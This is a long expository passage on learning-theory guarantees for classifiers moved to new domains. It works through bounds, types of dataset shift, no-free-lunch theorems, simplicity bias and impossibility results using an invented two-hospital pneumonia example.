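# Performance guarantees for AI predictions in unseen domains, and the assumptions they need

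## What a performance guarantee promises and what changes in a new domain

In machine learning, a developer gives an algorithm many example inputs with their correct answers, called labels, and the algorithm returns a program that assigns labels to new inputs. A performance guarantee is a mathematical upper limit on how often this program will be wrong on future cases. Most such guarantees come from statistical learning theory, a field that began in Russia in the 1960s. The standard ones assume that future cases arise in the same way as the examples did.

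AI systems are often used in settings that differ from the ones they were trained in. Developers train driving software in a few cities and want it to work in many more. A translation system learns from United Nations documents and then has to translate the colloquial requests of ordinary users. Arjovsky (2019) gives both examples in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* and calls such problems unsolvable without assumptions about the task. So anyone who offers a guarantee for a new setting has to choose an assumption, which people relying on the guarantee then have to judge.

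Take an invented case. Hospital A has trained a classifier that reads a chest X-ray and answers "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and its developers now offer the classifier to hospital B. The patients of hospital A, with their X-rays and diagnoses, form a domain: a probability distribution over inputs and their correct labels. Hospital A is the source domain, because it supplied the labelled training data. Hospital B is the target domain, where the doctors will use the predictor. The error of a predictor $h$ in a domain is the probability that it is wrong on a fresh case from there:

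$$\mathrm{err}_A(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim A}[h(x) \neq y].$$

A domain includes labels as well as inputs because the input doesn't always determine the label. For example, two patients with indistinguishable X-rays can have different diagnoses. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule that uses only height will be wrong for at least 40% of people that tall. Some error therefore comes from the domain itself, and better engineering cannot remove it.

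Hospital A's algorithm picked its rule from a hypothesis class, the set of predictors available to the method. The VC dimension measures the size of this class as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose every rule in the class has the form "pneumonia if a certain blood marker exceeds $t$". A single patient can get either label, depending on $t$. But if two patients have different values, no threshold labels the one with the lower value sick and the other healthy, so the VC dimension is 1.

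### The guarantee inside one hospital

Suppose the developers test the finished classifier on $n$ new patients of hospital A, chosen independently. Each patient counts as 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the observed error is the average of these numbers. This average can fall below the true error by chance, and *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) derives the standard bound on how far in a few steps.

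1. Let $\Delta$ be the true error minus the observed error. Its expected value is zero, because every test patient is a fresh draw from hospital A.
2. The $n$ results are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma limits how widely $\Delta$ can spread: $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\Delta}] \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$ for every $\lambda > 0$.
3. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$) turns this into $\Delta \le \lambda/(8n) + \ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
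4. The choice $\lambda = \sqrt{8n\ln(1/\delta)}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

The result is that, with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{err}_A(h) \;\le\; \text{observed error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A model that makes 100 mistakes on 2,000 test patients has a test error of 5%. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\delta) = \ln 20$ is about 3.0. The margin is $\sqrt{3.0/4000}$, or about 2.7 percentage points, so the true error at hospital A is at most about 7.7%.

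Because each answer is either right or wrong, we can calculate a tighter bound. It is the largest true error rate at which 100 or fewer mistakes in 2,000 would still have a 5% chance of occurring, which is about 5.9%. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) attributes this method to Langford, and *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends the exact binomial calculation whenever the loss is always 0 or 1. The square-root formula gives a looser bound, but it makes it easier to see how the margin shrinks as $n$ grows.

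The 95% means that if hospital A repeated the whole test many times, drawing new patients each time, the bound would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. The 95% is not the chance that a given patient gets the right diagnosis.

The guarantee depends heavily on two conditions. The test cases must be independent, so 2,000 X-rays from 500 patients do not count as 2,000 independent cases. The developers must also have fixed the classifier before they looked at the test data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf show why with a predictor that memorises its training cases and answers "1" for every other case. In their example, it makes no mistakes on the training data but is wrong on half of all new cases.

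A guarantee computed from the training data has to cover every predictor that the algorithm might have picked, and here the VC dimension enters. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the bounds that von Luxburg and Schölkopf present give a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}\left(d\,\ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

With 2,000 training cases and 95% confidence, the bound allows the true error to exceed the observed error by 16 percentage points for $d = 1$, 38 for $d = 10$ and 97 for $d = 100$. At $d = 100$ the bound is vacuous (true but uninformative), because an observed error of 5% gives an upper limit above 100%. Neural networks with millions of adjustable parameters have VC dimensions far beyond 100, which is a good reason to rely on a separate test set instead. But Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that developers tend to reuse a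 test set over many rounds of improvement, which leaks information from it into training and makes the reported performance unrealistic.

### The step that fails at hospital B

Now the next patient walks into hospital B. Steps 2 to 4 of the derivation still go through. Step 1 does not. The test results have the expected value $\mathrm{err}_A(h)$, because the test patients came from A, and the formula only ever limits the distance between an average and its own expected value. For hospital B the honest version is

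$$\mathrm{err}_B(h) \;\le\; \text{observed error at A} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} + \big[\mathrm{err}_B(h) - \mathrm{err}_A(h)\big].$$

The test controls the first two terms. Nothing in hospital A's records limits the bracket, and a larger test at A only shrinks the square root. Castro and colleagues write that if the mismatch between domains is unconstrained, performance in the new domain can be arbitrarily poor, and learning from the training set is arguably pointless. Impossibility theorems make this precise. A relatedness assumption can limit the bracket. It is a stated restriction on how the target domain may differ from the source.

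A new domain can also be the same hospital at a later time, such as Hospital A next winter. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* attributes changes in medical data over time to causes such as new clinical protocols, seasonal variation and recording errors.

### Three ways in which the hospitals can differ

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in any domain is the product of two factors, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(y\mid x)$ is how probable each label is given the input. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to sort the differences between hospitals. The table applies it to the invented classifier, with invented numbers.

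| Kind of shift | What changes at B | What stays the same | Hospital example | Error at A and at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of X-ray occurs | The label probabilities for each X-ray | B treats many more patients with old lung scars | 5%, then 13% |
| Label shift | How common pneumonia is | The X-rays found among the sick and among the healthy | B starts using the classifier during an outbreak | 5%, then 8% |
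| Changed input-label relation | The label probabilities for a given X-ray | Possibly nothing | B's doctors use a stricter definition of pneumonia | 5%, then anything up to 100% |

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 3% of patients without scars and 23% of patients with them. If 10% of hospital A's patients have scars, the overall error there is 5%. If half of hospital B's patients have them, the error is 13%, even though the classifier is no worse at reading any particular X-ray. We can calculate B's error this way only because A's data include both groups. If B's patients were children and the classifier had been trained on adults, we would have no error rate for children to use in the calculation. Castro and colleagues note that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation that are missing from the training data.

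For the outbreak, suppose the classifier misses 14% of the sick and raises a false alarm for 4% of the healthy. Its error is again 5% when 10% of patients are sick, but rises to 8% when 40% are sick. The probability that a flagged patient has pneumonia also rises, from about 70% at A to about 93% in the outbreak. Label shift is generally not a case of covariate shift because the same answer from the classifier now implies a different probability of disease. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in a normal month and much stronger evidence in an epidemic. They argue that label shift suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, and an outbreak changes the number of sick people without changing the symptoms the disease causes.

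The relation between input and label can change for administrative reasons. Castro and colleagues describe an international project in which some centres use slightly different grading scales, or have trainees do the labelling where others use senior radiologists. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy X-ray pattern that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Differences in treatment can also change the relation. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the case of a model that predicts deterioration in heart patients. The model will overstate the danger at a hospital that intervenes earlier, because the same physiological state leads to fewer bad outcomes there. In the extreme case where B reversed every label, a 5% error would become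 95%. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for inconsistent labelling without explicit assumptions about how the labels changed, and suggest that the hospitals may have to recalibrate labels or annotate some of the data again.

Papers use these terms differently. Most define covariate shift as in the table, with the label probabilities fixed. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes to drop that requirement and use the term for any change in the inputs. The difference matters because a guarantee depends on the label probabilities staying fixed. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* illustrates covariate shift with a site where patients have higher levels of a cardiac marker, so that predicted risk goes up while the true rate of events does not. Under the strict definition, this is probably something else. Either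 the risk at a given marker level has fallen, or the model was already wrong for patients with high levels.

Scanner differences are also easy to misclassify. Abdelsamea and colleagues list them among the common causes of covariate shift, but Castro and colleagues put them in a separate category. The separate category seems safer because if B's scanner shows healthy tissue in the same grey that A's scanner shows fluid, the same image carries a different probability of disease at the two hospitals, which covariate shift rules out.

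Two hospitals can also differ in several of these ways at once. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, therefore treat mixtures of label shift and covariate shift as a separate case. They argue that detecting a shift is not enough, because the right correction depends heavily on the type of shift.

### What a complete claim has to state

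The statement "the classifier is 95% accurate" omits most of what hospital B needs to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of a full statement. A learner receives $m$ labelled cases from the source domain and $n$ unlabelled cases from the target domain. It succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of both samples, its predictor's error in the target domain is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than that of the best predictor in the hypothesis class.

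This promise limits error relative to the best available predictor. With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, it permits an error of 4% if that predictor errs on 2% of B's patients, and 32% if it errs on 30%. A buyer who wants to know how many patients will get a wrong diagnosis needs an absolute limit, or a separate argument that the hypothesis class contains a predictor that is accurate for hospital B.

The claim must also name its measure of error. Lipton and colleagues imagine a training set in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. A program that never diagnoses pneumonia is useless, yet its error on that set is only 0.1%. Where a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, the claim should state the rates of missed cases and false alarms separately. Label shift is another reason to separate them, because it changes the overall error but neither of these rates.

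A guarantee also specifies its target domains, which may be hospital B alone or a whole family of hospitals. If it covers a family, it needs a way to combine the hospitals' errors. Arjovsky mostly uses the worst case, the highest error in any domain of the family, but concedes that one very hard domain can dominate this figure and hide differences between predictors in all the others. Averages hide more than the worst case does. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that a predictor with an average error of 25% could be perfect in three quarters of the domains and wrong on every case in the rest.

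Their own goal is in between. They treat hospitals as random draws from a population of hospitals and require that the error not exceed a threshold $\tau$ in all but a fraction $\gamma$ of them. This guarantee involves three probabilities that are easy to confuse. If $\tau$ is 10% and both $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are 5%, the guarantee is that, with 95% confidence over the choice of training hospitals and their patients, at least 95% of hospitals in the population will have an error of no more than 10% among their own patients. Hospital B could still be one of the remaining hospitals, where the error is higher. The guarantee also would not cover B if it were outside the population, which could happen if the developers recruited only large teaching hospitals and B is a rural clinic.

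Finally, settings differ in what data the developer has from the target. If there is none, the task is domain generalisation, which means learning from several source domains in the hope that what they share also holds in the next one. Domain adaptation is learning with labelled source data plus some data from the target, usually unlabelled. Hospital B can often supply X-rays cheaply, but confirmed diagnoses take time and money. The developer can estimate the input frequencies at B from unlabelled X-rays, but has to make assumptions about the label probabilities. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010) also examines how to combine a small amount of labelled target data with plentiful source data.

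With even a few labels from B, the single-hospital formula applies to B directly. Suppose B draws 200 of its own patients at random, confirms their diagnoses and finds that the classifier is wrong on 10 of them, or 5%. The margin is 8.7 percentage points, so with 95% confidence the error at B is at most 13.7%. This bound is weaker than the 7.7% from hospital A, but it needs no assumption about how the two hospitals are related.

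## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove and what they leave open

In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that no learning method can guarantee finding an accurate classifier from training data for every possible relation between findings and diagnoses, even if every patient comes from the same hospital. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems. They concern methods for finding a classifier, whereas the test on 2,000 patients at hospital A measured one that already existed. Researchers have since proved related results for changes of domain and for the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

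### A proof by counting

Suppose hospital A records three yes-or-no findings for each patient: fever, cough and a raised blood marker. That makes $2^3 = 8$ kinds of patient. Suppose also that the findings determine the diagnosis, so the correct labelling is one of the $2^8 = 256$ ways to label the eight kinds "pneumonia" (P) or "no pneumonia" (N). The training data contain patients of six of these kinds. Only four of the 256 labellings agree with the six known labels, because the other two kinds can be PP, PN, NP or NN.

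*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents the same count with bowls of oatmeal that are tasty or not. The table shows the count for two methods that make different predictions about one of the unseen kinds.

| True labels of the two unseen kinds | Error of a method that answers PP | Error of a method that answers PN |
|---|---|---|
| PP | 0% | 50% |
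| PN | 50% | 0% |
| NP | 50% | 100% |
| NN | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Every method has to give one of four answers for the two unseen kinds. Each answer is completely right under one labelling, completely wrong under another and half right under the remaining two. Average accuracy across the four labellings is therefore 50%, whether the method analysed the six known kinds closely or ignored them.

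The argument works for any number of inputs. If there are $N$ possible inputs and the training data cover $n$ of them, $2^{N-n}$ labellings fit the data, and any given unseen input has the label P in exactly half of these. So either answer is wrong half the time:

$$\text{average error on unseen inputs, over all labellings} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The original theorem also covers cases in which the findings leave the diagnosis uncertain. Each kind of patient then has its own probability of pneumonia. The average over all such probabilities, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, is again one half, however common each kind of patient is. Schaffer called this a conservation law because a method's gains over guessing in some situations are offset by its losses in others.

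The theorem counts errors only on inputs missing from the training data, and it assumes every mistake is equally bad. With other ways of scoring, some methods can be better on average. For example, if the task is to predict a number and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, always predicting the middle of the range has a lower average penalty than always predicting the maximum.

### One bad situation for every learner

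Most students now meet a different version, from the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. For any learning method and any number $n$ of training cases smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a domain in which some predictor makes no errors. Yet in that domain, with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the training cases, the method returns a predictor with an error rate of at least 1/8. The proof reuses the counting argument.

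1. Pick $2n$ of the possible inputs and consider domains in which only these occur, all equally often. There are $2^{2n}$ ways to label them. Each labelling gives a domain with a perfect predictor, namely the labelling itself.
2. A sample of $n$ cases contains at most $n$ different inputs, so at least half of the $2n$ inputs are missing from it.
3. For any missing input, pair up the labellings that differ only there. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the method returns the same predictor for both, and this predictor is wrong on the missing input under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the error on missing inputs is therefore 1/2.
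4. Missing inputs make up at least half of the domain, so the average error over the whole domain is at least 1/4. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average. Under that labelling the method's expected error is at least 1/4.
5. Let $p$ be the probability that the error is 1/8 or more under that labelling. The error is never above 1, and otherwise it is below 1/8, so $\tfrac14 \le p + \tfrac18(1-p)$. This gives $p \ge 1/7$.

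The condition on $n$ is easy to meet. Twenty yes-or-no findings distinguish 1,048,576 kinds of patient, so the theorem applies to every training set of up to 524,287 patients. It also applies to any archive of X-rays, because none will ever contain half of all possible images.

The theorem complements the VC bound for a single hospital. If a method can return any labelling of the possible inputs, the VC dimension of its hypothesis class equals the number of possible inputs, and the VC bound is informative only when there are many more training cases than possible inputs.

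Wolpert and Schaffer's theorem is an exact statement about an average over all situations, and its importance depends on whether that average is relevant to anyone. The textbook theorem instead concludes that every method has at least one domain where it predicts badly, counting errors on all inputs, including those in the training data. It leaves open how common such domains are and whether any real hospital resembles one.

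The textbook theorem also allows some methods to be better than others. In the domain where a given method fails, a method that always returned the correct labelling would make no errors, so the failure is due to the method and not to noise in the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot about predicting sequences. He shows that, for certain kinds of method and standards of success, no method is best, because for every computable method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more.

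### The claim that all methods are equivalent

Wolpert drew a stronger conclusion from his theorem in the 1990s, that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". His best-known example compares cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning methods, with anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, a developer trains each candidate on part of the data, tests it on the rest and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but keeps the candidate with the most errors. The two procedures do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible situations, weighted equally.

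Few people would let a hospital use anti-cross-validation, so either our intuitions or the equal weighting of labellings must be wrong. Rao and colleagues blamed the weighting in 1995. If all labellings are equally likely, the label of each unseen kind of patient is a fair coin flip, independent of all the other labels. Six known labels then carry no information about the seventh, and having more known labels wouldn't help. Equal weighting therefore amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything, and under that assumption all methods perform equally.

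In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies that he ever recommended the equal weighting as a description of the world. He calls it a tool and emphasises a formula behind the theorem, in which one factor describes how the method responds to data and another describes how probable each situation is. Performance depends on how well the two match. Showing that the world is non-uniform is therefore not enough to defend cross-validation. The non-uniformity has to favour cross-validation in particular, and according to Wolpert nobody has written down the assumption that would guarantee this.

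He also argues that the methods tie again when the average is taken over all the ways situations could be distributed, instead of over the situations themselves. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this second average needs a justification as much as the first did. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of a probability distribution from which the universe's learning problems are drawn, and they place the burden of proof on whoever assumes one.

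I think the critics of the equal weighting are right. Without it, there is no longer a reason to call all methods equivalent. But their argument doesn't affect the textbook theorem, whose conclusion never used that weighting.

### Guarantees relative to a chosen model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald begin their own defence of learning theory with the inputs a learning method needs. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a method as a rule that turns data alone into a predictor, but many standard methods also need a hypothesis class, which the developer chooses. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the predictor with the fewest errors on the training data from the class the developer supplies, so it is incomplete without one.

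For a finite class $H$ and $n$ independent training cases, the expected error of the chosen predictor exceeds that of the best predictor in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |H|}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 patients, this bound is 1.9 percentage points. It holds for every domain, however the labels depend on the inputs. The same mathematics shows that a method that picks the rule with the *most* training errors gets a rule whose expected error is within 1.9 points of the worst in the class. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. If a developer trains 1,000 methods on half of the 10,000 cases and uses the other half to choose one, the chosen method's expected error is at most 2.6 points above that of the best method trained on the first half.

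These guarantees are compatible with the theorem that picking the best rule in a class and picking the worst do equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show this by working out what the class must look like if both results hold. When unseen inputs make up nearly the whole domain, both procedures have an average error of 50% under the equal weighting. The guarantees put the first procedure's error close to that of the best rule and the second's close to that of the worst, so the best rule must have an average error of at least about 48% and the worst at most about 52%. Picking the worst rule can therefore beat picking the best only when every rule in the class is close to coin-flipping.

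Wolpert objects to such guarantees because they treat the unknown true labelling as fixed and average over possible training sets, although the developer has only one. This is the long-standing dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics. The 95% in hospital A's test likewise describes how often the method's bound would hold over repeated samples, not the probability that this particular classifier is good. Calculating that probability requires a prior, meaning a judgement of how likely each labelling was before the data came in.

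The guarantee is only relative to the best rule in the class, so the developer still needs a reason to believe that the class contains a good one. It also assumes that training cases and future cases come independently from the same domain.

This defence is even weaker for neural networks. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, which is possible only if their hypothesis class is enormous. Yet the same networks did well on new images when they were trained on the real labels. The size of the class cannot explain that success, so the useful bias must come from how the training procedure chooses among the many predictors that fit the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that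 deep learning has no clear distinction between the method and the model.

### Do real problems and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity?

One candidate for that bias is a preference for simple predictors. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. Almost all strings are incompressible by this measure. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. So in an average over all labellings, almost every labelling has no pattern.

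Unlike random labels, real labels can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on a range of datasets and added up the bits needed to store each compressed network and correct its mistakes. For most of the tabular datasets and for two standard image datasets, the total was well below the size of the raw labels, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random.

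They then looked for the same tendency in the networks. In one experiment, they turned rows of tables, such as records of airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on them. Such networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which makes no sense for the columns of a table. The networks still performed well, and a bound based on their compressed size accounted for most of that performance.

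Another experiment used number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i)\times i$. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. Larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. To test whether this preference came from training, Goldblum and colleagues also drew 100,000 sequences from untrained, randomly initialised versions of the older GPT-2. On average, these sequences were simpler than sequences of coin flips.

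Goldblum and colleagues also claim that developers can automate the choice of model, and they support this with a calculation. Suppose a developer compares 100 million models on 20,000 validation cases and keeps the best. They calculate that, with 99% probability, the gap between its validation error and its true error is less than 3.4 percentage points, though the formula they cite gives 2.4. The number of models matters little because only its logarithm enters the bound.

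This evidence makes the equal weighting look irrelevant to practice, but it is less clear how far the shared bias extends. People collect and label datasets because they expect to find a pattern, so datasets are not a random sample of problems. Teney and colleagues reported in 2025 that the usual simplicity bias suits image classification but hurts performance on some other tasks, including some with tabular data. Goldblum and colleagues also treat a trained model's failure on cases outside its training distribution as a different question, so even if they are right about hospital A, predictions at hospital B need a separate argument.

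### Simple in which language?

The most serious objection concerns the word "simple". Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps round after 18. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does it do to 0? Most people would guess $f_1(x) = x$ and answer 0. But

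$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits the three observations equally well and gives 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit them, and each possible answer for 0 has the same number of functions behind it.

Learning theory gives no reason to choose $f_1$ over $f_2$. A small class is less likely to contain a function that fits by accident, and $f_1$ belongs to a class of only 361 functions, the straight lines. But $f_2$ also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, so the theory gives both classes the same guarantee.

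The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in the mid-twentieth century. He defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if no one examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" only because we define it in terms of green and blue. In a language that has "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, the definition of "green" has to mention a date.

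Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same objection to the appeal to simplicity in deep learning. A predictor that is short in one programming language can be long in another, so choosing the language is part of choosing the bias. Classical theory avoids the problem because it uses the size of a class, which does not depend on how anyone describes its members. A small class can consist entirely of complicated predictors and still have a good guarantee. Conversely, the class of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has only one adjustable number, $\alpha$, but infinite VC dimension.

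There are bounds that use the length of an individual predictor. With $K$ for the length in bits, one of those that Goldblum and colleagues use is

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 20,000 training cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 13 percentage points if the predictor is 1,000 bits long, but 59 points if the same predictor takes 20,000 bits in another language. Either bound is valid if the developer fixed the language before looking at the data. But the bound is only useful if accurate predictors happen to be short in the chosen language. Sterkenburg and colleagues count this need for short predictors as an assumption about the problem, and they know of no theorem that would remove it.

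The choice of language can matter when data are limited. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable choice can produce any preference at all among sequences of a given finite length. A common answer is that the choice matters little in the long run, because a program in one general-purpose language will run in any other if an interpreter comes first. The two program lengths therefore differ by at most the length of the interpreter, which becomes negligible with unlimited data but may not be negligible with 20,000 patients.

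Despite this objection, Goldblum and colleagues' measurements still show that networks of a few types work on many kinds of data. But the objection means that we can't infer that a predictor will be accurate just because it is simple. We also need evidence about the task.

### Universal induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed the most general form of the simplicity bias in 1964. His method predicts the next item in a sequence by combining the predictions of every possible computer program. A program of length $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more. Programs that predict badly lose weight as data arrive.

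The guarantee is easy to derive. Score a predictor by its log loss, which is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when it gave probability $p$ to what then happened. A coin-flip guess costs one bit. The probability that the mixture assigns to a whole sequence is a weighted sum over programs, so it is at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that any single program assigns. Taking logarithms,

$$\text{loss of the mixture} \le \text{loss of the program} + \ell.$$

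The mixture's total loss is at most 1,000 bits more than that of a 1,000-bit program, which averages to at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions. This bound holds for every sequence, so it requires no assumption about the world.

The mixture's guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because it is also relative, with the set of all programs replacing the hypothesis class. For most sequences, no short program predicts better than a coin flip, and in those cases the mixture doesn't either. Wolpert's objection that such work merely assumes a prior is therefore fair against anyone who infers that the predictions will be accurate, but it doesn't apply to the inequality itself.

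Ebtekar and colleagues try to answer the objection about language by giving the method access to everything the learner already knows, including all known programming languages. A program then counts as short if it is easy to specify using that knowledge. They prove that a rival can do substantially better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. They accept that this does not ensure accurate predictions.

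No computer can run Solomonoff's method, because that would require determining which programs eventually produce output, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in general. Ebtekar and colleagues see signs that modern AI systems approximate the method, but they leave open whether networks favour short programs in general, so a hospital cannot base a numerical guarantee on the resemblance.

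### The link to Hume

David Hume posed the underlying problem in the eighteenth century. We expect the future to resemble the past, but logic alone cannot justify this expectation, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because an argument from past success already assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical version of the first half of this argument. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of the second half. They treat each solved learning problem as a single observation and ask what a series of them implies about the next. The same counting argument shows that the earlier problems don't rule out any possible next problem, and that each possibility is consistent with equally many continuations. A method's long record of success supports its future success only if the next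 problem resembles the earlier ones in the relevant way.

The philosopher Elliott Sober found a gap in Hume's reasoning. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. Hospital A's developers can therefore defend a much narrower assumption than the uniformity of nature, for example that patients with similar X-rays tend to have similar diagnoses, which a radiologist can dispute. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this assumption will rest on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own. That regress is a problem for all empirical knowledge, and machine learning does not make it worse.

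The theorems do establish that every method needs a bias, a tendency to favour some predictors over others that fit the data equally well. No bias suits every situation. Evidence can show whether a particular bias suits hospital A, and the test on 2,000 patients provided such evidence. If the labels of unseen kinds of patient were coin flips, a classifier would have less than one chance in $10^{400}$ of making 100 or fewer mistakes on 2,000 of them. The developers can rule out coin-flip labels at hospital A without knowing why their method works, because they have its patients' confirmed diagnoses.

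## Why more data from one domain cannot settle predictions in an unrelated one

For hospital B, the developers have at most some X-rays without confirmed diagnoses. Suppose A treats only adults, B treats only children, and an X-ray always determines the diagnosis. Now imagine two possible worlds. Every patient's X-ray is the same in both, and so is every adult's diagnosis, but every child who is sick in world 1 is healthy in world 2, and vice versa.

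No learning method does well in both worlds.

1. The developers have labelled cases from A and unlabelled X-rays from B. The worlds differ only in the children's diagnoses, which nobody has supplied, so any given data set is equally likely in both.
2. From the same data, a method returns the same predictor $h$. (If the method uses random numbers, fix those too.)
3. For each child, $h$ gives the right answer in exactly one of the two worlds. Its errors at hospital B therefore satisfy $\mathrm{err}_1(h) + \mathrm{err}_2(h) = 1$.
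4. Two numbers that sum to 1 cannot both be below 1/2, so every data set leads to an error of at least 50% in one world or the other.
5. The probabilities of these two failures therefore sum to at least 1. So in at least one world, the method's error is 50% or more with probability at least 1/2.

This argument holds whether there are ten patients or ten billion, whereas the margin for a single hospital shrinks as the test grows. Flipping a coin for each child gives an expected error of 50% in both worlds, so no method beats guessing in the worst case.

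If the worlds differ on only a fraction $\Delta$ of B's patients, the two errors sum to at least $\Delta$, so one of them is at least $\Delta/2$. For example, if 30% of B's patients are children and the rest are adults like A's, every predictor has an error of at least 15% in one of the worlds.

Data from more hospitals do not help if those hospitals all resemble A. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) considers developers who want to serve rural patients using data from well-funded medical centres. Each centre's data eliminate the hypotheses that do badly there. Without an assumption about how the centres relate to the rural clinic, nothing in the data favours one surviving hypothesis over another. The paper therefore offers only a conditional guarantee that the predictor's error at the clinic will be at most slightly higher than that of the worst surviving hypothesis. In the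 earlier example of adults and children, the correct rules for both worlds survive, and each is wrong about every child in the other world, so the guarantee allows an error of 100%.

### Similar inputs and a fixed labelling rule

Children's X-rays look different from adults', but the problem can remain even when the two hospitals' inputs are alike. Ben-David and colleagues show this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* with an example of interleaved points. A version with 2,000 points numbers them from 0 to 1,999 along a line. The source domain consists of the 1,000 odd numbers, all labelled 0, and the target domain consists of the 1,000 even numbers, all labelled 1. Within each domain, every point is equally likely. The hypothesis class contains the threshold rules, which answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 from the cut-off upwards.

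Odd and even numbers alternate, so their counts in any interval differ by at most one, and the probability of landing in the interval differs by at most 1/1,000 between the domains. (The paper's distance measure doubles this difference to 0.002; the value stated in the paper omits a constant factor.) Covariate shift also holds, since every point has one fixed label. The class has VC dimension 1 and contains a perfect rule for each domain, with the cut-off at 0 for the source and at 2,000 for the target.

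But no rule has a low error in both domains. A rule with a cut-off at 1 answers 1 only at point 0, so it makes no errors in the source but is wrong on 999 of the 1,000 target points. Each time the cut-off passes another odd and another even point, the source error rises by 1/1,000 and the target error falls by 1/1,000. The joint error, the smallest sum of source and target errors that any one rule achieves, is therefore 0.999. A developer who fits a threshold to all the source points gets 0% error there and at least 99.9% in the target.

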